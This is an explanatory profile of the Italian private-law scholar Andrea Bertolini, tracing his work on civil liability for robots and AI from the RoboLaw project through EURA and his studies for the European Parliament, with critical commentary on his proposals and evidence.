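# Andrea Bertolini: a private lawyer's career in robotics and AI regulation

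## Who is Andrea Bertolini, and what does he do at Sant'Anna?

Andrea Bertolini is an associate professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a public university in Pisa, where he also directs EURA, a centre on the regulation of robotics and AI. He is known mainly for his work on who should bear civil liability when a robot or an AI system causes harm. Civil liability is the duty to compensate the victim, who enforces it by claiming damages, and it involves no punishment. The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) commissioned his main studies on the subject, including *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025).

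Bertolini published "Robots as Products", an article on liability rules for robots, in 2013. According to an older EURA profile of him, *Director & Scientific Coordinator*, he presented his own theory of liability to JURI in 2014, three years before Parliament adopted its recommendations on civil law rules for robotics.

### Training and posts

Bertolini holds a joint degree from Sant'Anna and the University of Pisa, a doctorate in private law from Sant'Anna, and an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, from Yale Law School. He is allowed to practise as an attorney in Italy and New York. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Andrea Bertolini* lists all this without dates. He was first a post-doctoral fellow. By June 2016 he was an assistant professor, the title he has in Sant'Anna Magazine's *Regulation of Robotics in Europe* (2016), and he still held that rank in 2018, when EURA was about to open. He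 had become an associate professor by July 2025, according to the title page of his study for Parliament. He also teaches private law as an adjunct at the University of Pisa. The University of Pisa's *Andrea Bertolini* also lists him as a member of the European Law Institute, an association that works on the reform of European law.

### A private lawyer first

Private law governs how people and companies deal with one another: contracts, property, and torts, which are wrongs for which one person owes another compensation. Much of Bertolini's writing in the field is not about technology. He wrote a study of European commercial contract law for JURI and a 2016 article on how EU mortgage rules protect borrowers who default.

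Il Mulino published his book *Il postcontratto* ("The post-contract") in 2018. It is 523 pages long, according to the list in EURA's *Andrea Bertolini*, and concerns what the parties to a contract may still owe each other once the contract is over. For example, if a firm has delivered a machine and been paid, and both sides have done everything they agreed to do, does the seller have to keep supplying spare parts?

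The parties sometimes settle such matters themselves, through a promise not to compete, a secrecy clause or a warranty. Where they have not, courts have used the general principle of good faith to derive duties to supply parts or give information. In *Il postcontratto*, Bertolini argues that interests connected with the contract but independent of it can survive its full performance, termination or nullity. He identifies these interests case by case, then sorts them into what German lawyers call *Fallgruppen*, groups of cases with a common structure. This is very traditional legal scholarship, but he approaches robots in the same order, considering the interests at stake before the legal category.

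The other half of his method is law and economics, which means judging a legal rule by the behaviour it induces. A lawyer trained only in doctrine would instead ask what the rule means and whether it fits the rest of the code. If the law makes it very hard to repossess the home of a borrower who defaults, for instance, lenders may charge more or turn poorer applicants away, which hurts some of the people the rule was meant to help. The subtitle of Bertolini's mortgage article includes "eterogenesi dei fini", an Italian expression for such unintended consequences. When he applies the method to robots, he asks how a liability rule affects safety and whether anyone will still want to build and buy the machine.

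### Who pays for a broken leg

The rules he compares are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same accident, such as a car failing to brake at a crossing and breaking a cyclist's leg.

Under fault-based liability, the cyclist recovers damages from the driver only if he acted carelessly or intentionally. She might show that he was reading a message. If he was paying attention and pressed the pedal in time, he owes her nothing, and she has to seek compensation from someone else or bear the loss.

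Strict liability does not depend on the defendant's fault. If the law makes the car's owner strictly liable, the cyclist has to show that the car injured her and how much the injury cost. The owner then pays even if he maintained the car perfectly. Owners know this in advance and can buy insurance.

Under product liability, the cyclist can claim against the manufacturer. In the EU, this liability rests on the Product Liability Directive, a 1985 law that makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products. The EU adopted a revised version in 2024. The cyclist need not show that the carmaker was careless, but she must show that the car was defective. Under the 1985 text, a product is defective when it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect", given how the producer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when it went into circulation. Brakes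 that fail on a dry road in a new car would meet that test, but brakes that need a longer distance on ice probably would not.

She bears the burden of proving the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them, and will probably need an engineer and access to the wreck to do so. Even if she succeeds, the carmaker can use the development-risk defence. It escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the car into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Suppose the brake fluid slowly corroded a new alloy through a reaction that no chemist had yet described. The brakes were defective and the defect broke her leg, but the carmaker pays nothing. Lawyers usually classify product liability as strict liability, but the defect test and this defence bring back some of the old questions about blame.

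In *AI & Civil Liability*, a chapter of his centre's collection *The Eura Policy Papers* by Bertolini, Carli and colleagues, Bertolini considers accidents involving a car that drives itself part of the time. When two ordinary cars collide, one of the drivers is nearly always responsible, and malfunctions cause only a small share of accidents. With a partly automated car, the human may have been wrong to switch the system on, or too distracted to take over when it prompted him. The software, the road infrastructure or the data connection between them may have failed. The driver is liable for fault, the owner is often strictly liable, the manufacturer is liable under what Bertolini calls "potentially semi-strict" rules, and the service providers may be liable in contract. Lawmakers did not design these rules to overlap. The cyclist has to find out which of them applies and prove causation against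 the right party, and if that costs more than she could recover for a broken leg, she may not sue.

He cites the record of the 1985 directive as evidence that this difficulty is real. Courts have decided few cases under it, and those cases mainly involve either simple products, such as raw materials, or products such as medicines, where the injury is grave enough to justify an expensive lawsuit. This pattern would be expected if the cost of proof deters claimants, but it is not conclusive. The low number of judgments could also mean that producers settle early or that most products are safe, although these explanations account less well for the concentration of cases in these two groups.

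In the chapter, he recommends naming one responsible party in advance, making that party strictly liable to the victim, and letting it recover the money afterwards from others in the supply chain who contributed to the harm. He opposes a single rule for all AI and suggests starting with medicine, road vehicles and capital markets, where automation is already advancing.

Bertolini mostly rejects the usual argument for liability in law-and-economics textbooks, that the threat of paying damages makes producers careful. He writes that liability rules have little or no effect on conduct before an accident, and he leaves investment in safety to product safety regulation, the standards and checks that a product has to meet before sale. He thinks liability does affect incentives to use and adopt a technology. A reader who believes that lawsuits make manufacturers more careful will find his case for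 a simple, payment-first rule weaker than he does.

### From a summer school to a centre

Bertolini began working on robotics through RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on robotics and law coordinated at Sant'Anna by Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law. When it ended, he concluded that the training of lawyers and engineers had to change. In Robohub's *Europe regulates robotics* (2017), he wrote that lawyers tend to assume far-fetched machines or misjudge which technical feature matters, and gave the notion of autonomy as an example. He thought this led to poor scholarship, which can end up in legislation. He also thought engineers were being drawn into legal and philosophical debates about their own devices that they weren't equipped to follow.

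The Jean Monnet programme, through which the European Commission funds teaching on EU subjects, funded Bertolini's module "Europe Regulates Robotics". The module ran from September 2015 to August 2018, according to up2europe's *Europe Regulates Robotics*, and was planned to include a yearly summer school and two seminars.

The first summer school took place in Pisa from 11 to 16 July 2016. Mady Delvaux-Stehres, a member of the European Parliament, opened it by presenting Parliament's draft recommendations on robotics. Mihalis Kritikos, a parliamentary policy analyst who had helped to write the draft, and an engineer from the Italian robot maker Comau also attended. Classes covered liability models, privacy, machine ethics and robot design, and the students toured Sant'Anna's robotics laboratories in nearby Pontedera. Bertolini reports that five of them went on to take part in the 2017 European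 Robotics Forum in Edinburgh. He wrote this while advertising the second edition, so his enthusiasm about the class is less informative than the guest list, which included people who were still writing the EU's first text on robot liability.

From 2015 Bertolini coordinated RELIABLE ("Rethinking Ethical and Legal Implications of Advanced Bionic Limbs and Exoskeletons"), a project funded by the Italian research ministry. Its aim, according to Robohub's *Andrea Bertolini*, was to develop new liability models for such devices. Bionic limbs are a good test of his thinking because their users gain a great deal from them, so a liability rule that keeps the limbs off the market harms the people it is meant to protect. Also in 2015, he published an article on robotic prostheses and the structure of liability rules. From 2017 he coordinated the work on "Liability and Risk Management" in INBOTS ("Inclusive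 Robotics for a Better Society"), a project under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme.

EURA followed in October 2018 as a "Centre of Excellence", also with Jean Monnet funding. Its name is pronounced like *jura*, Latin for "rights". Five Sant'Anna institutes take part: Dirpolis (law, politics and development, where Bertolini works), BioRobotics, Management, TeCIP (communication and perception technologies) and Economics. EURA's *The Centre of Excellence* gives the number as four but names all five, and its *Departments & Collaborating institutions* describes each of them separately. The Commission's funding has since ended, and Sant'Anna now describes the centre as "previously funded".

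Some of the claims that EURA and its host university make about the centre do not hold up well. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *EURA* calls it the first hub for research on law and technology created in Europe, but the University of Oslo has had a research centre for computers and law since 1970. EURA's *Policy paper* promises a new policy paper every year, but the collection that contains the liability chapter covers the centre's work since August 2018 in one volume, which looks more like a final report than an annual series. There is also no obvious way to measure the "worldwide network of experts" that EURA says it creates.

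The teaching and events are better documented. EURA ran a doctoral course on the law and economics of robotics and AI, and a boot camp on industrial innovation, which in September 2020 consisted of 24 academic hours online. A workshop series had reached its sixth session by October 2020. In 2022 the centre advertised its fourth summer school and third annual conference. It also announced a morning event on regulating AI for 4 July 2022 with Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who led its work on the EU AI Act. Two of the centre's junior fellows, Francesca Episcopo and Nicoleta-Angela Cherciu, wrote a study of online platforms with Bertolini for Parliament's technology panel. EURA's *Study on the Liability of Online Platforms* summarises that work.

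That is a respectable output for a small teaching centre, but it is unclear how much of the work continues. The newest event on EURA's home page is the December 2022 conference. The centre may have slowed down when the grant ran out, or it may have stopped updating its website. Bertolini still signed his 2025 study for Parliament as EURA's director.

### A seat at AI4Industry

Since 2024 he has also had a role in Italian industrial policy, as a member of the four-person supervisory board of the AI4Industry foundation. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2024), the Italian prime minister's office, appointed him by decree in May of that year, on the designation of the finance ministry. The decree's word for his position is *consigliere*, which here means a board member. Sant'Anna also puts him on the board, as a "counselor", but EURA's current profile of its director calls him the foundation's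 "Legal Advisor", probably because *consigliere* can also mean "adviser". His term lasts until the foundation approves its accounts for 2026, he may serve one more, and the pay is €2,000 a year before tax.

The foundation now calls itself AI4I, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence for Industry. Under the statute that AI4I (2024) published, its legal name is the "Italian research centre for the automotive sector", and "AI4Industry" is a label for promotional use. Three ministries founded it in Turin to support research on AI and its transfer to industry. The law assigns it €20 million a year, but the 2025 budget cut this to €18 million for each of the following three years, according to AI4I's *Bilancio 2024* (2025). Bertolini also sits on its Good Practices Committee, which advises on the responsible use of AI.

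On 6 May 2025 he appeared before the Italian Parliament for AI4I, where he sits on the board, at a hearing on the government's AI bill. In *Audizione al Parlamento del 6 Maggio 2025*, Bertolini (2025) argued that the EU AI Act is mainly a product safety law, and that national law still applies to a product after it has passed the required checks.

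## How did the RoboLaw project bring him to robots, and what did he conclude?

By the time of that hearing, Bertolini had been working on the relationship between safety rules and liability for more than ten years. He began that work in RoboLaw, a project that started in 2012 and brought lawyers together with engineers, philosophers and specialists in human enhancement. The European Commission paid €1.4 million of the project's €1.9 million budget, according to an Economist article excerpted in *Robot jurisprudence* (Siegel, 2014). Researchers from Tilburg University in the Netherlands took part alongside Palmerini's group in Pisa, and LMU Munich hosted a page for the project.

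RoboLaw aimed to "lay the groundwork for a framework of 'robolaw' in Europe", according to its *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. The team found no laws specific to robots in the countries it studied, so it examined how general rules on safety, liability, intellectual property, privacy and contracts would apply to robots.

The main result was the *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, which the consortium released on 22 September 2014. They cover driverless vehicles, robotic prostheses, surgical robots and care robots. For each machine, engineers explain how it works, followed by ethical and legal analyses and recommendations to lawmakers. Bertolini wrote the legal analysis of prostheses and, with F. Azzarri, that of surgical robots. M. Schellekens wrote about self-driving cars and L. Nocco about care robots. In Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014), Bertolini explains that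 the group chose the machines partly based on what its engineers knew about, which is one reason drones are missing.

### Why "robot" is not a legal category

In *Robots as Products*, published in 2013 while the project was running, Bertolini argues that lawyers cannot usefully define "robot". If a robot is a machine that looks human, walks and talks, a robot vacuum cleaner is not one. Defining it as any machine that performs a task autonomously would exclude robots with a human at the controls, and would also cover other devices that run unattended, such as cash dispensers.

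Bertolini offers his own definition of a robot, but only as a description. It covers machines with or without a body, under human control or not, doing simple or complicated work, so it is too broad to determine which rule applies to a given machine. He would rather classify each machine by its physical form, level of autonomy, function, environment and interaction with people, and then ask whether any of these traits calls for a different rule. By October 2014 he was presenting it as the RoboLaw project's own position that there would be no code for robots as a single category.

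Aneta Podsiadla had gone further at a conference at Stanford in April 2013. According to Bertolini, she argued in her paper that regulating robotics was unnecessary for the time being and that rigid rules could stifle innovation, and she cited RoboLaw as an example of this danger. She wanted to assess existing law first. Bertolini replied in his footnotes that RoboLaw had begun by doing that, and he called her conclusion "rather bold if not naïve". He also pointed out that she had suggested capping liability in the US and moving from strict to fault-based liability in Europe, both of which would require new rules. If he reports her correctly, she was inconsistent. But their views were closer than his tone suggests, since both thought existing law already covered robots and both were open to lighter liability in some cases.

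In the Robohub article, Bertolini gives a more general answer, using a time machine as an example. If someone invented one tomorrow and the first traveller did not come back, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under existing rules. So if the legislature does nothing, courts will apply rules that nobody chose with the machine in mind. Bertolini concludes that opponents of a new kind of robot would often do better to block legislation than to demand it.

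### Strong and weak autonomy

Lawyers who thought that robots needed new liability rules usually pointed to the robots' autonomy. Bertolini thought they were using the word for two different things, which he separated with a distinction from work by Gutman, Rathgeber and Syed. A machine with strong autonomy sets its own goals and freely acts on them, while one with weak autonomy works unsupervised towards a goal that a person has set. A driverless car has weak autonomy because it chooses its lane and speed but not whether to make the trip.

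He thinks only strong autonomy would turn a machine from an object into a legal subject, with rights and duties of its own. No robot had it in 2013. If one ever did, he thinks ordinary law could govern it, because it could own property, pay damages and fear punishment. He would prefer that nobody built one, because a robot that is free to choose might choose to harm people. If its makers programmed it so that it could not, it would no longer be free and would be a tool again.

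He also reports a Kantian argument that an artificial moral agent is a contradiction in terms, because the human decision to create it denies its freedom from the start. This argument seems too broad, since parents also decide to have children, sometimes for purposes of their own, and few people conclude that the children are not free. Bertolini accepts that the argument won't satisfy everyone, and his conclusions about liability do not depend on it.

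He argues that weak autonomy does not change the legal position. He compares the machine to an agent who signs contracts for a client. The agent is a free adult who chooses between offers, yet the contract still binds the client who set the goal. He rejects a comparison with animals, whose keepers are often liable because animals are unpredictable. A dog that chases a cat and trips its owner is following its instinct against its training, whereas a robot that misjudges its surroundings is still carrying out the task its makers gave it. The user can also be liable on ordinary grounds. If the instructions for a robot vacuum cleaner say to keep the door shut and the user leaves it open, the user may have to pay for what the machine damages next door.

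### Machines that learn

Machines that learn are a harder case. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that they create a "responsibility gap", because a programmer loses control of a machine that changes its own rules while in use, and so cannot justly be held responsible for what it does. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting.

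Bertolini would hold the lift's producer liable because it could have foreseen that traffic changes, for instance when a conference fills one floor for a few days, and should have fitted an override. He adds that most learning takes place before sale. Just as nobody gives a blind person a half-trained guide dog, a producer should not sell a half-trained robot. A producer that lets the machine go on learning after the sale has made a design decision and should bear the consequences.

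Bertolini's argument depends on the difference between unpredictable and unforeseeable. A carmaker cannot predict when a pedestrian will step into the road, but it can easily foresee that some will. Bertolini counts a risk as unforeseeable only if existing science could not recognise it, or if it comes from a use too remote for anyone to anticipate. This answers Matthias well on whether the producer *may* be liable. However, the victim still has to prove that a safer design was possible, which is likely to be difficult when the behaviour came from training rather than from a line of code an expert can point to. Bertolini also assumes that someone can list all of a machine's tasks in advance, however many there are. This is reasonable for a lift or a car, but less so for a general-purpose AI model, which people use for whatever they can describe.

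He also argues that liability need not follow control. Employers pay for harm their employees cause at work, and parents for harm their children cause, although children are much harder to predict than robots. He cites a 1976 Italian decision under which a parent may be liable even if away on holiday at the time. Private law moves a cost from one person to another, and lawmakers may pick the person who can most easily insure against it. He concludes that robots are products, and that product liability applies to them unless there is a specific reason for another rule.

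### The functional approach

Whether product liability is a good rule for a given robot is a separate question, which Bertolini answers with his functional approach, choosing rules by their effects on people and markets, not by what a machine supposedly is. He considers the number of likely buyers, market failures, how much society wants the machine, and fundamental rights. A robot vacuum cleaner needs no special treatment. A driverless car has a huge potential market, so compulsory insurance might work. His clearest candidate for a special rule is the robotic prosthesis, which in his account is neither autonomous nor capable of learning.

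He and Palmerini presented this approach to JURI on 24 September 2014, two days after the *Guidelines* came out. Their paper, *Regulating Robotics*, is part of *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* (2014), by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues. Bertolini wrote the chapters on liability and technical standards, and Palmerini wrote those on Europe's role, fundamental rights and human enhancement.

In these chapters he already argues, as he does later, that the burden of proof under the Product Liability Directive keeps some victims from suing, and he doubts that the directive makes products much safer. He adds that complex lawsuits use up money that could have gone to victims. Producers may also face a technology-chilling effect, in which legal costs they cannot predict or bear discourage them from making something useful.

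He proposed to separate safety from compensation. Independent standards bodies would write narrow technical requirements, such as for upper-limb prostheses, and update them often. Producers would have to meet these requirements before selling anything. EU rules at the time were much broader. The medical devices directive, for example, covered both surgical gloves and exoskeletons. Insurance or a fund would compensate victims, and the arrangement would depend on the machine.

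- For driverless vehicles, the owner would buy third-party insurance and the insurer would pay the victim. If the insurer could then sue the carmaker, most of the chilling effect would remain, so he suggested exempting carmakers whose vehicles met the standards. Alternatively, victims could claim from their own insurer or from a fund.
- For prostheses, he proposed a no-fault scheme, a fund that pays victims without proof of fault or defect.
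- For surgical robots, he suggested limiting patients' right to sue the producer. They could still sue the surgeon for malpractice and the hospital for a failure of the machine, and the hospital could recover from the producer. He feared that patients would otherwise turn malpractice claims into product claims, which do not require proof of fault, and drive producers out of a market that had only a few. He also wanted patients to have access to the robot's recordings of the operation.
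- For care robots, he recommended black-box recorders and raised the possibility of legal personhood.

The plan relies heavily on standards, most of which did not exist in 2014. Bertolini notes that neither the international nor the European standards organisations had written one for robotic prostheses. Palmerini, in her part of the paper, doubts that private standards bodies would put social and constitutional values ahead of self-interest. Bertolini answers only that lawmakers must first ensure that these bodies are competent and impartial.

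### A hand that lets go of the wheel

If a woman's robotic hand opens and releases the steering wheel while she is driving, the car could swerve and injure her and a pedestrian. The same failure while she was carrying groceries home would only break some eggs.

Under the Product Liability Directive, she and the pedestrian can claim from the hand's producer if they prove that the hand was defective. This may be difficult even if experts can examine the hand in a laboratory, because it works by interpreting a biological signal from the wearer's body. In *Robotic prostheses as products enhancing the rights of people with disabilities* (2015), Bertolini notes that a decoder reads a signal of 900 milliseconds much more accurately than one of 300, but that such a long wait makes a hand impractical in daily life. Experiments on monkeys had reached an average accuracy of about 85%. The hand may therefore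 have misread her signal even though it worked as its engineers intended, and a court would have to decide how much safety she was entitled to expect.

If they win, the producer pays a sum that depends on what the wearer was doing at the time. The producer cannot forecast that sum and has few customers to spread it over. Bertolini counts fewer than two million amputees in the US, not all of whom could use a robotic limb. Insurers may refuse to cover the risk, and the producer may decide not to make the hand. He finds this outcome hard to reconcile with the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, which commits states to promoting assistive technology.

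Under his no-fault scheme, the woman and the pedestrian would instead apply to the fund and show that the hand was involved in the crash. Producers would pay into the fund through a tax or a share of the sale price, and the state might add money. It would not matter whether the hand was defective or anyone was at fault, and she could not sue the producer of a certified hand. In the 2015 article he adds an exception for producers who acted with intent or gross negligence. He also suggests that the fund might pay for significant bodily harm but not for other pain and suffering, so she would probably receive less than a court could award, but sooner and with more certainty.

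Some disputes would remain because the scheme excludes harm unrelated to the prosthesis. Bertolini gives the wearer's own negligence as an example. If she was looking at her phone when the hand opened, somebody would still have to work out what caused the crash. In the JURI paper, he mentions an Austrian man with two prosthetic arms who died in a car adapted for him. He uses the case to illustrate how hard it would be to find out whether an arm had failed.

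### What the aircraft evidence supports

Bertolini and Palmerini argue that protecting producers from lawsuits need not make products more dangerous, and they cite an American exemption for "commercial aircrafts" as evidence. They write that accidents did not increase and that an industry close to collapse prospered again. Their description of the exemption is wrong, because the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 covered small aircraft, not airliners, and protected their manufacturers only once an aircraft was 18 years old. Bertolini describes it correctly in his 2015 article, where he names the study he relies on.

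That study is Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), which used the 18-year cut-off to estimate how the loss of liability affected accidents. Tabarrok reports in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, so "did not increase" is an understatement. But the manufacturers had built these aircraft decades earlier and no longer controlled them. The fall in accidents therefore reflects the behaviour of owners and pilots, who apparently took more care once they could not sue the manufacturer. It is not evidence of how a manufacturer designs a new product when it expects no lawsuits. Manufacturers were still fully liable for a new aircraft for 18 years, whereas Bertolini would exempt a certified prosthesis from the day of sale.

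The result is also somewhat inconvenient for his no-fault scheme. If pilots are more careful when they cannot get compensation from the manufacturer, prosthesis wearers might be less careful when a fund pays them promptly and without argument, a problem economists call moral hazard. Bertolini recognises this and suggests administrative sanctions, criminal liability and safety standards to address it. Wearers' interest in protecting their own bodies would not necessarily rule out the problem, because pilots have their lives at stake and still seem to have responded to whether they could get compensation.

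An older study of the same industry, *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (2008), better supports the technology-chilling effect. Nelson and Drews found that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. With fewer new aircraft sold, the fleet grew older, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Bertolini fears that liability could have a similar effect on prostheses.

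It is less clear that the same would happen in Europe. Bertolini contrasts the expensive litigation and excessive damages that critics see in the American system with the small number of European cases. He bases his forecast for robotic limbs on reasoning about a small market with unpredictable costs, and gives no example of a European product that liability drove away. RoboLaw's final report is also more cautious than he is. According to CORDIS, it describes a trade-off in which heavy liability may make robots safer and more acceptable to the public but slow their introduction. The aircraft studies give some reason to try a separate compensation scheme for prostheses, but they do not show that technical standards can replace producers' liability in keeping products safe.

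### Legal personhood on the model of a company

The most unusual proposal in the JURI paper concerned care robots. Bertolini expected these robots to get into situations that nobody could foresee, so the development-risk defence might protect the producer and leave the victim without compensation. The law could therefore treat the robot as a separate entity with its own capital, like a company. The robot would charge for its services, keep part of the money to pay for any damage, and pass the rest to its owner as a dividend. Investors could hold shares in it, and it could make authorised purchases.

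This does not contradict his view that robots are products. Companies have legal personhood because it is useful, not because they have minds. But he had already explained in *Robots as Products* why personhood achieves little for liability. Somebody has to provide the robot's capital and bears the loss, so personhood mainly limits how much that investor can lose. Insurance or a simple cap on damages would do the same. The investor might even be worse off than a producer under the existing rules, because the robot would pay for every accident, whether or not it was defective. The JURI paper repeats the point about insurance straight after the proposal, so he probably wanted personhood listed as an option and was not recommending it. RoboLaw's final report also raises the practical problem of who would represent a robot in court.

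His later writing gives firmer reasons for rejecting the idea that advanced machines should be responsible for their actions in place of the people who design or operate them. In *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022), he and Francesca Episcopo call this idea "the exceptionalist claim". They argue that it is theoretically incorrect and practically inadequate, and attribute it to misunderstandings about what legal responsibility is for. They still accept that legal personhood may simplify some legal relations, but lawmakers would have to justify it for a specific class of machines on technical legal grounds, and it would not imply that the machines are alive or have any moral status.

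EU law has not taken up the option. It now treats even the most advanced AI systems as mere products with different levels of risk, as Pizzetti observes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*.

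## What did he advise EU institutions up to 2023, and did they follow it?

Bertolini had more success with his views on who should pay for accidents. He presented them to JURI at a public hearing on 21 April 2016, according to the Europe Regulates Robotics Summer School's *Dr. Bertolini's presentation on the Regulation of Robotics at the JURI Committee* (2016). JURI had a working group on robotics, and Mady Delvaux-Stehres was drafting its report. Bertolini also called for a European Robotics Agency to develop technical standards, according to EU Reporter's *Rise of the robots*.

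In *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016), the same summer school credited his 2014 appearance with starting the debate that led Parliament to set up its robotics group. The school was promoting its own coordinator, and the only evidence it gave was that his appearance came before the group was set up.

### The risk-management approach

Bertolini asked JURI to stop looking for whoever had been negligent. The law would instead hold liable the person able to "minimize risks and deal with negative impacts", in the words of an undated notice, Sant'Anna School's *From RoboLaw Project to the New European Regulation*. He worked this out in detail in a study for JURI in July 2020, which has the same title as his 2025 study. There, Bertolini wants lawmakers to proceed as follows:

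1. Take one class of machines, such as drones, that work in similar ways and raise similar legal problems.
2. Check whether victims can actually get compensation under the existing rules. If they can, leave the law alone.
3. If they cannot, pick the party best able to identify the risk, reduce it and manage its cost.
4. Make that party strictly liable, so that the victim has a single, obvious target for the claim. Bertolini calls this a "one-stop-shop".
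5. Let that party insure itself and add the premium to its prices, which spreads the cost over everyone who uses the technology.
6. Let it recover what it has paid from others in the supply chain who caused the harm, through contracts or a second lawsuit.

His model is EU consumer law. If a new washing machine does not work, the buyer takes it back to the shop, which must repair it, replace it or refund some or all of the price. The shop did not build the machine, but it is easy to find and already deals with the manufacturer. Insurance matters much more in his scheme, however, because a single injury can cost millions, while a shop's loss on a washing machine is roughly the price of the machine.

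The sixth step is the weakest. It moves the argument over who caused the accident to a later dispute between companies and their insurers. This is an improvement, because they can afford experts. But Bertolini concedes, when he discusses drones, that the burden of proof under the Product Liability Directive may obstruct these later claims too, in which case the party that paid the victim would also pay for other people's mistakes.

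### Why insurance is difficult

An insurer calculates a premium from how often accidents happen and how much they cost, and for a new robot it knows neither. In the summer of 2010, Sant'Anna's BioRobotics Institute tested DustCart, an autonomous robot that collected rubbish from 24 families and ten businesses in the village of Peccioli. The institute bought extra cover from its usual insurer, but nobody had accident data to base the price on. An insurer may accept that uncertainty for a supervised test of a few weeks, but is less likely to accept it for a product on general sale.

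A second uncertainty for insurers is whether their customer would be legally liable. If a carmaker, an owner and a software company might each have to pay for the same accident, all three need cover, and the buyer of the car pays for three policies. Naming one liable party in advance removes this duplication.

But it does not supply the missing accident data, so Bertolini opposes a general duty to insure. Such a duty could discourage new technology if insurers refuse cover or charge too much. Where the market fails, he would consider a no-fault scheme or a cap on damages.

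### Parliament's resolution of February 2017

Parliament adopted a resolution with recommendations on robotics in February 2017. That April, in the position paper *The legal issues of robotics* (Robohub, 2017), Bertolini called the resolution "of the greatest political and strategical importance". He had reason to be pleased, since the resolution included a risk-management approach, compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a European robotics agency.

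Paragraph 55 of the resolution explains the risk-management approach in almost the same words as Sant'Anna's notice about his appearance before JURI. This is the best evidence that he influenced the text, but the notice has no date, so its author could have copied the wording from Parliament.

Parliament did not adopt the approach as Bertolini understood it, though. According to The Parliament Magazine, Delvaux-Stehres said that liability could be strict or based on risk management, as long as the victim received compensation. Bertolini uses both, choosing the liable party on the basis of risk management and then holding that party strictly liable.

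The resolution was only a request to the Commission. Bertolini still had access to Parliament. In April 2018 he spoke about liability and insurance at a workshop that Delvaux-Stehres hosted there (Sant'Anna School, 2018), and he also wrote a study of drone liability for Parliament that year. But in 2020 he was still suggesting "a dedicated agency or group of experts" to monitor new technologies.

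### One rule for all AI?

In the 2017 paper, Bertolini wanted a broad legal definition of "robot" that included software, with narrower classes beneath it. By 2020 he had given up on the broad definition, at least for AI. He argues in the study that a self-learning toothbrush, a driverless car and a program that diagnoses illness have too little in common for one liability rule. The same software can also raise different problems depending on how it is used. Facial recognition is much less worrying when it unlocks a phone than when it is used for mass surveillance.

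Many lawyers prefer technology-neutral law, meaning rules that do not single out a technology. Such rules should last longer, because the legislature does not have to amend them for every invention, and they should not favour one company's solution over another's. They also treat victims alike. If a hospital is liable when a human assistant injures a patient, it seems arbitrary to excuse it when a machine doing the same job injures one.

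Bertolini accepts that victims of machines should be no worse off, but he doubts that general rules are neutral in practice. He points to the narrow range of products that reach court under the Product Liability Directive. If a faulty sensor makes an automated car bump into the one in front, the directive's 1985 text does not cover property damage below €500 or any damage to the defective car itself. Proving the defect would also cost more than a new bumper. Bertolini expects such accidents to become common, and if nobody sues, makers of unreliable products avoid a cost they should bear.

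He also points out that the law already treats road accidents, medical malpractice and nuclear power separately, and he sees no reason to merge these areas just because all of them will use AI. He returned to the dispute in a 2022 article, "Artificial Intelligence does not exist!". He approved of the EU's separate rules for drones and online platforms. In February 2021 Parliament published his study of platform liability, written with Cherciu and Episcopo. His 2023 study of commercial contract law for JURI had little to do with this debate.

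The evidence from the directive shows that a general rule can work unevenly, but not that a collection of special laws would work better. Under special laws, victims of a new machine would have to wait until the legislature noticed the problem, and Bertolini expects the reform of a single directive to be "complex and lengthy". They would still have the general rules in the meantime, but he considers those inadequate.

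### Four technologies

The study applies his method to four technologies, and he recommends new rules for some of them but not for others.

- Industrial robots need no new liability law. An injured worker can claim from the employer or the social security system, whether or not the robot was defective. The employer can then pursue the manufacturer, and it has enough technical knowledge to do so.
- For drones, most member states already make the operator strictly liable. Bertolini would extend this across the EU and hold the owner responsible for non-commercial drones, but he does not consider it urgent.
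- Diagnostic software puts doctors in a difficult position, because a patient may sue them for following a wrong diagnosis or for ignoring a correct one. He fears that they will order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. He would shield them and make the hospital, the producer or the service provider strictly liable.
- Automated driving needs a new EU law soon.

The diagnostic case also shows why he does not want to rely on product liability. If a producer discloses that its system is wrong 5% of the time, a wrong diagnosis within that margin is probably not a defect, even if it harms the patient.

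### A pedestrian and an automated car

In Bertolini's example for automated driving, a partly automated car runs over a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. She could sue the driver, the owner, the carmaker, the internet provider, the operator of the road infrastructure or, if the driver was using one, the mobility company. If she sues only one of them, the judge may decide that another was responsible, but suing them all raises her costs.

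EU law already requires car owners to insure against claims by third parties, and the pedestrian can claim directly from the insurer. But national law decides when anyone is liable. Germany's 2017 law makes the driver liable for failing to supervise the system or take back control when necessary, and makes the owner liable if the driver was not at fault. The UK's 2018 law requires insurance that covers people inside and outside the car when the automated system fails. An owner who fails to install a safety-critical update may lose that cover. Countries without special rules apply ordinary traffic law, and in some of them liability depends on fault.

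Bertolini considers three responses. If the EU does nothing, more countries will pass their own laws, as Germany and the UK have. If it revises the Product Liability Directive, that will take years and national courts will continue to apply the directive differently. He prefers a separate EU law that makes either the carmaker or the owner strictly liable.

If lawmakers made the carmaker liable, it or its insurer would pay the pedestrian. If the fault lay in the road equipment, the carmaker could recover the money from the equipment's operator. The carmaker would estimate these costs and include them in the price of its cars. If lawmakers made the owner liable, the owner's insurer would pay the pedestrian and could recover the money from the carmaker if the car was defective. Motorists would bear the cost either way, through car prices or insurance premiums.

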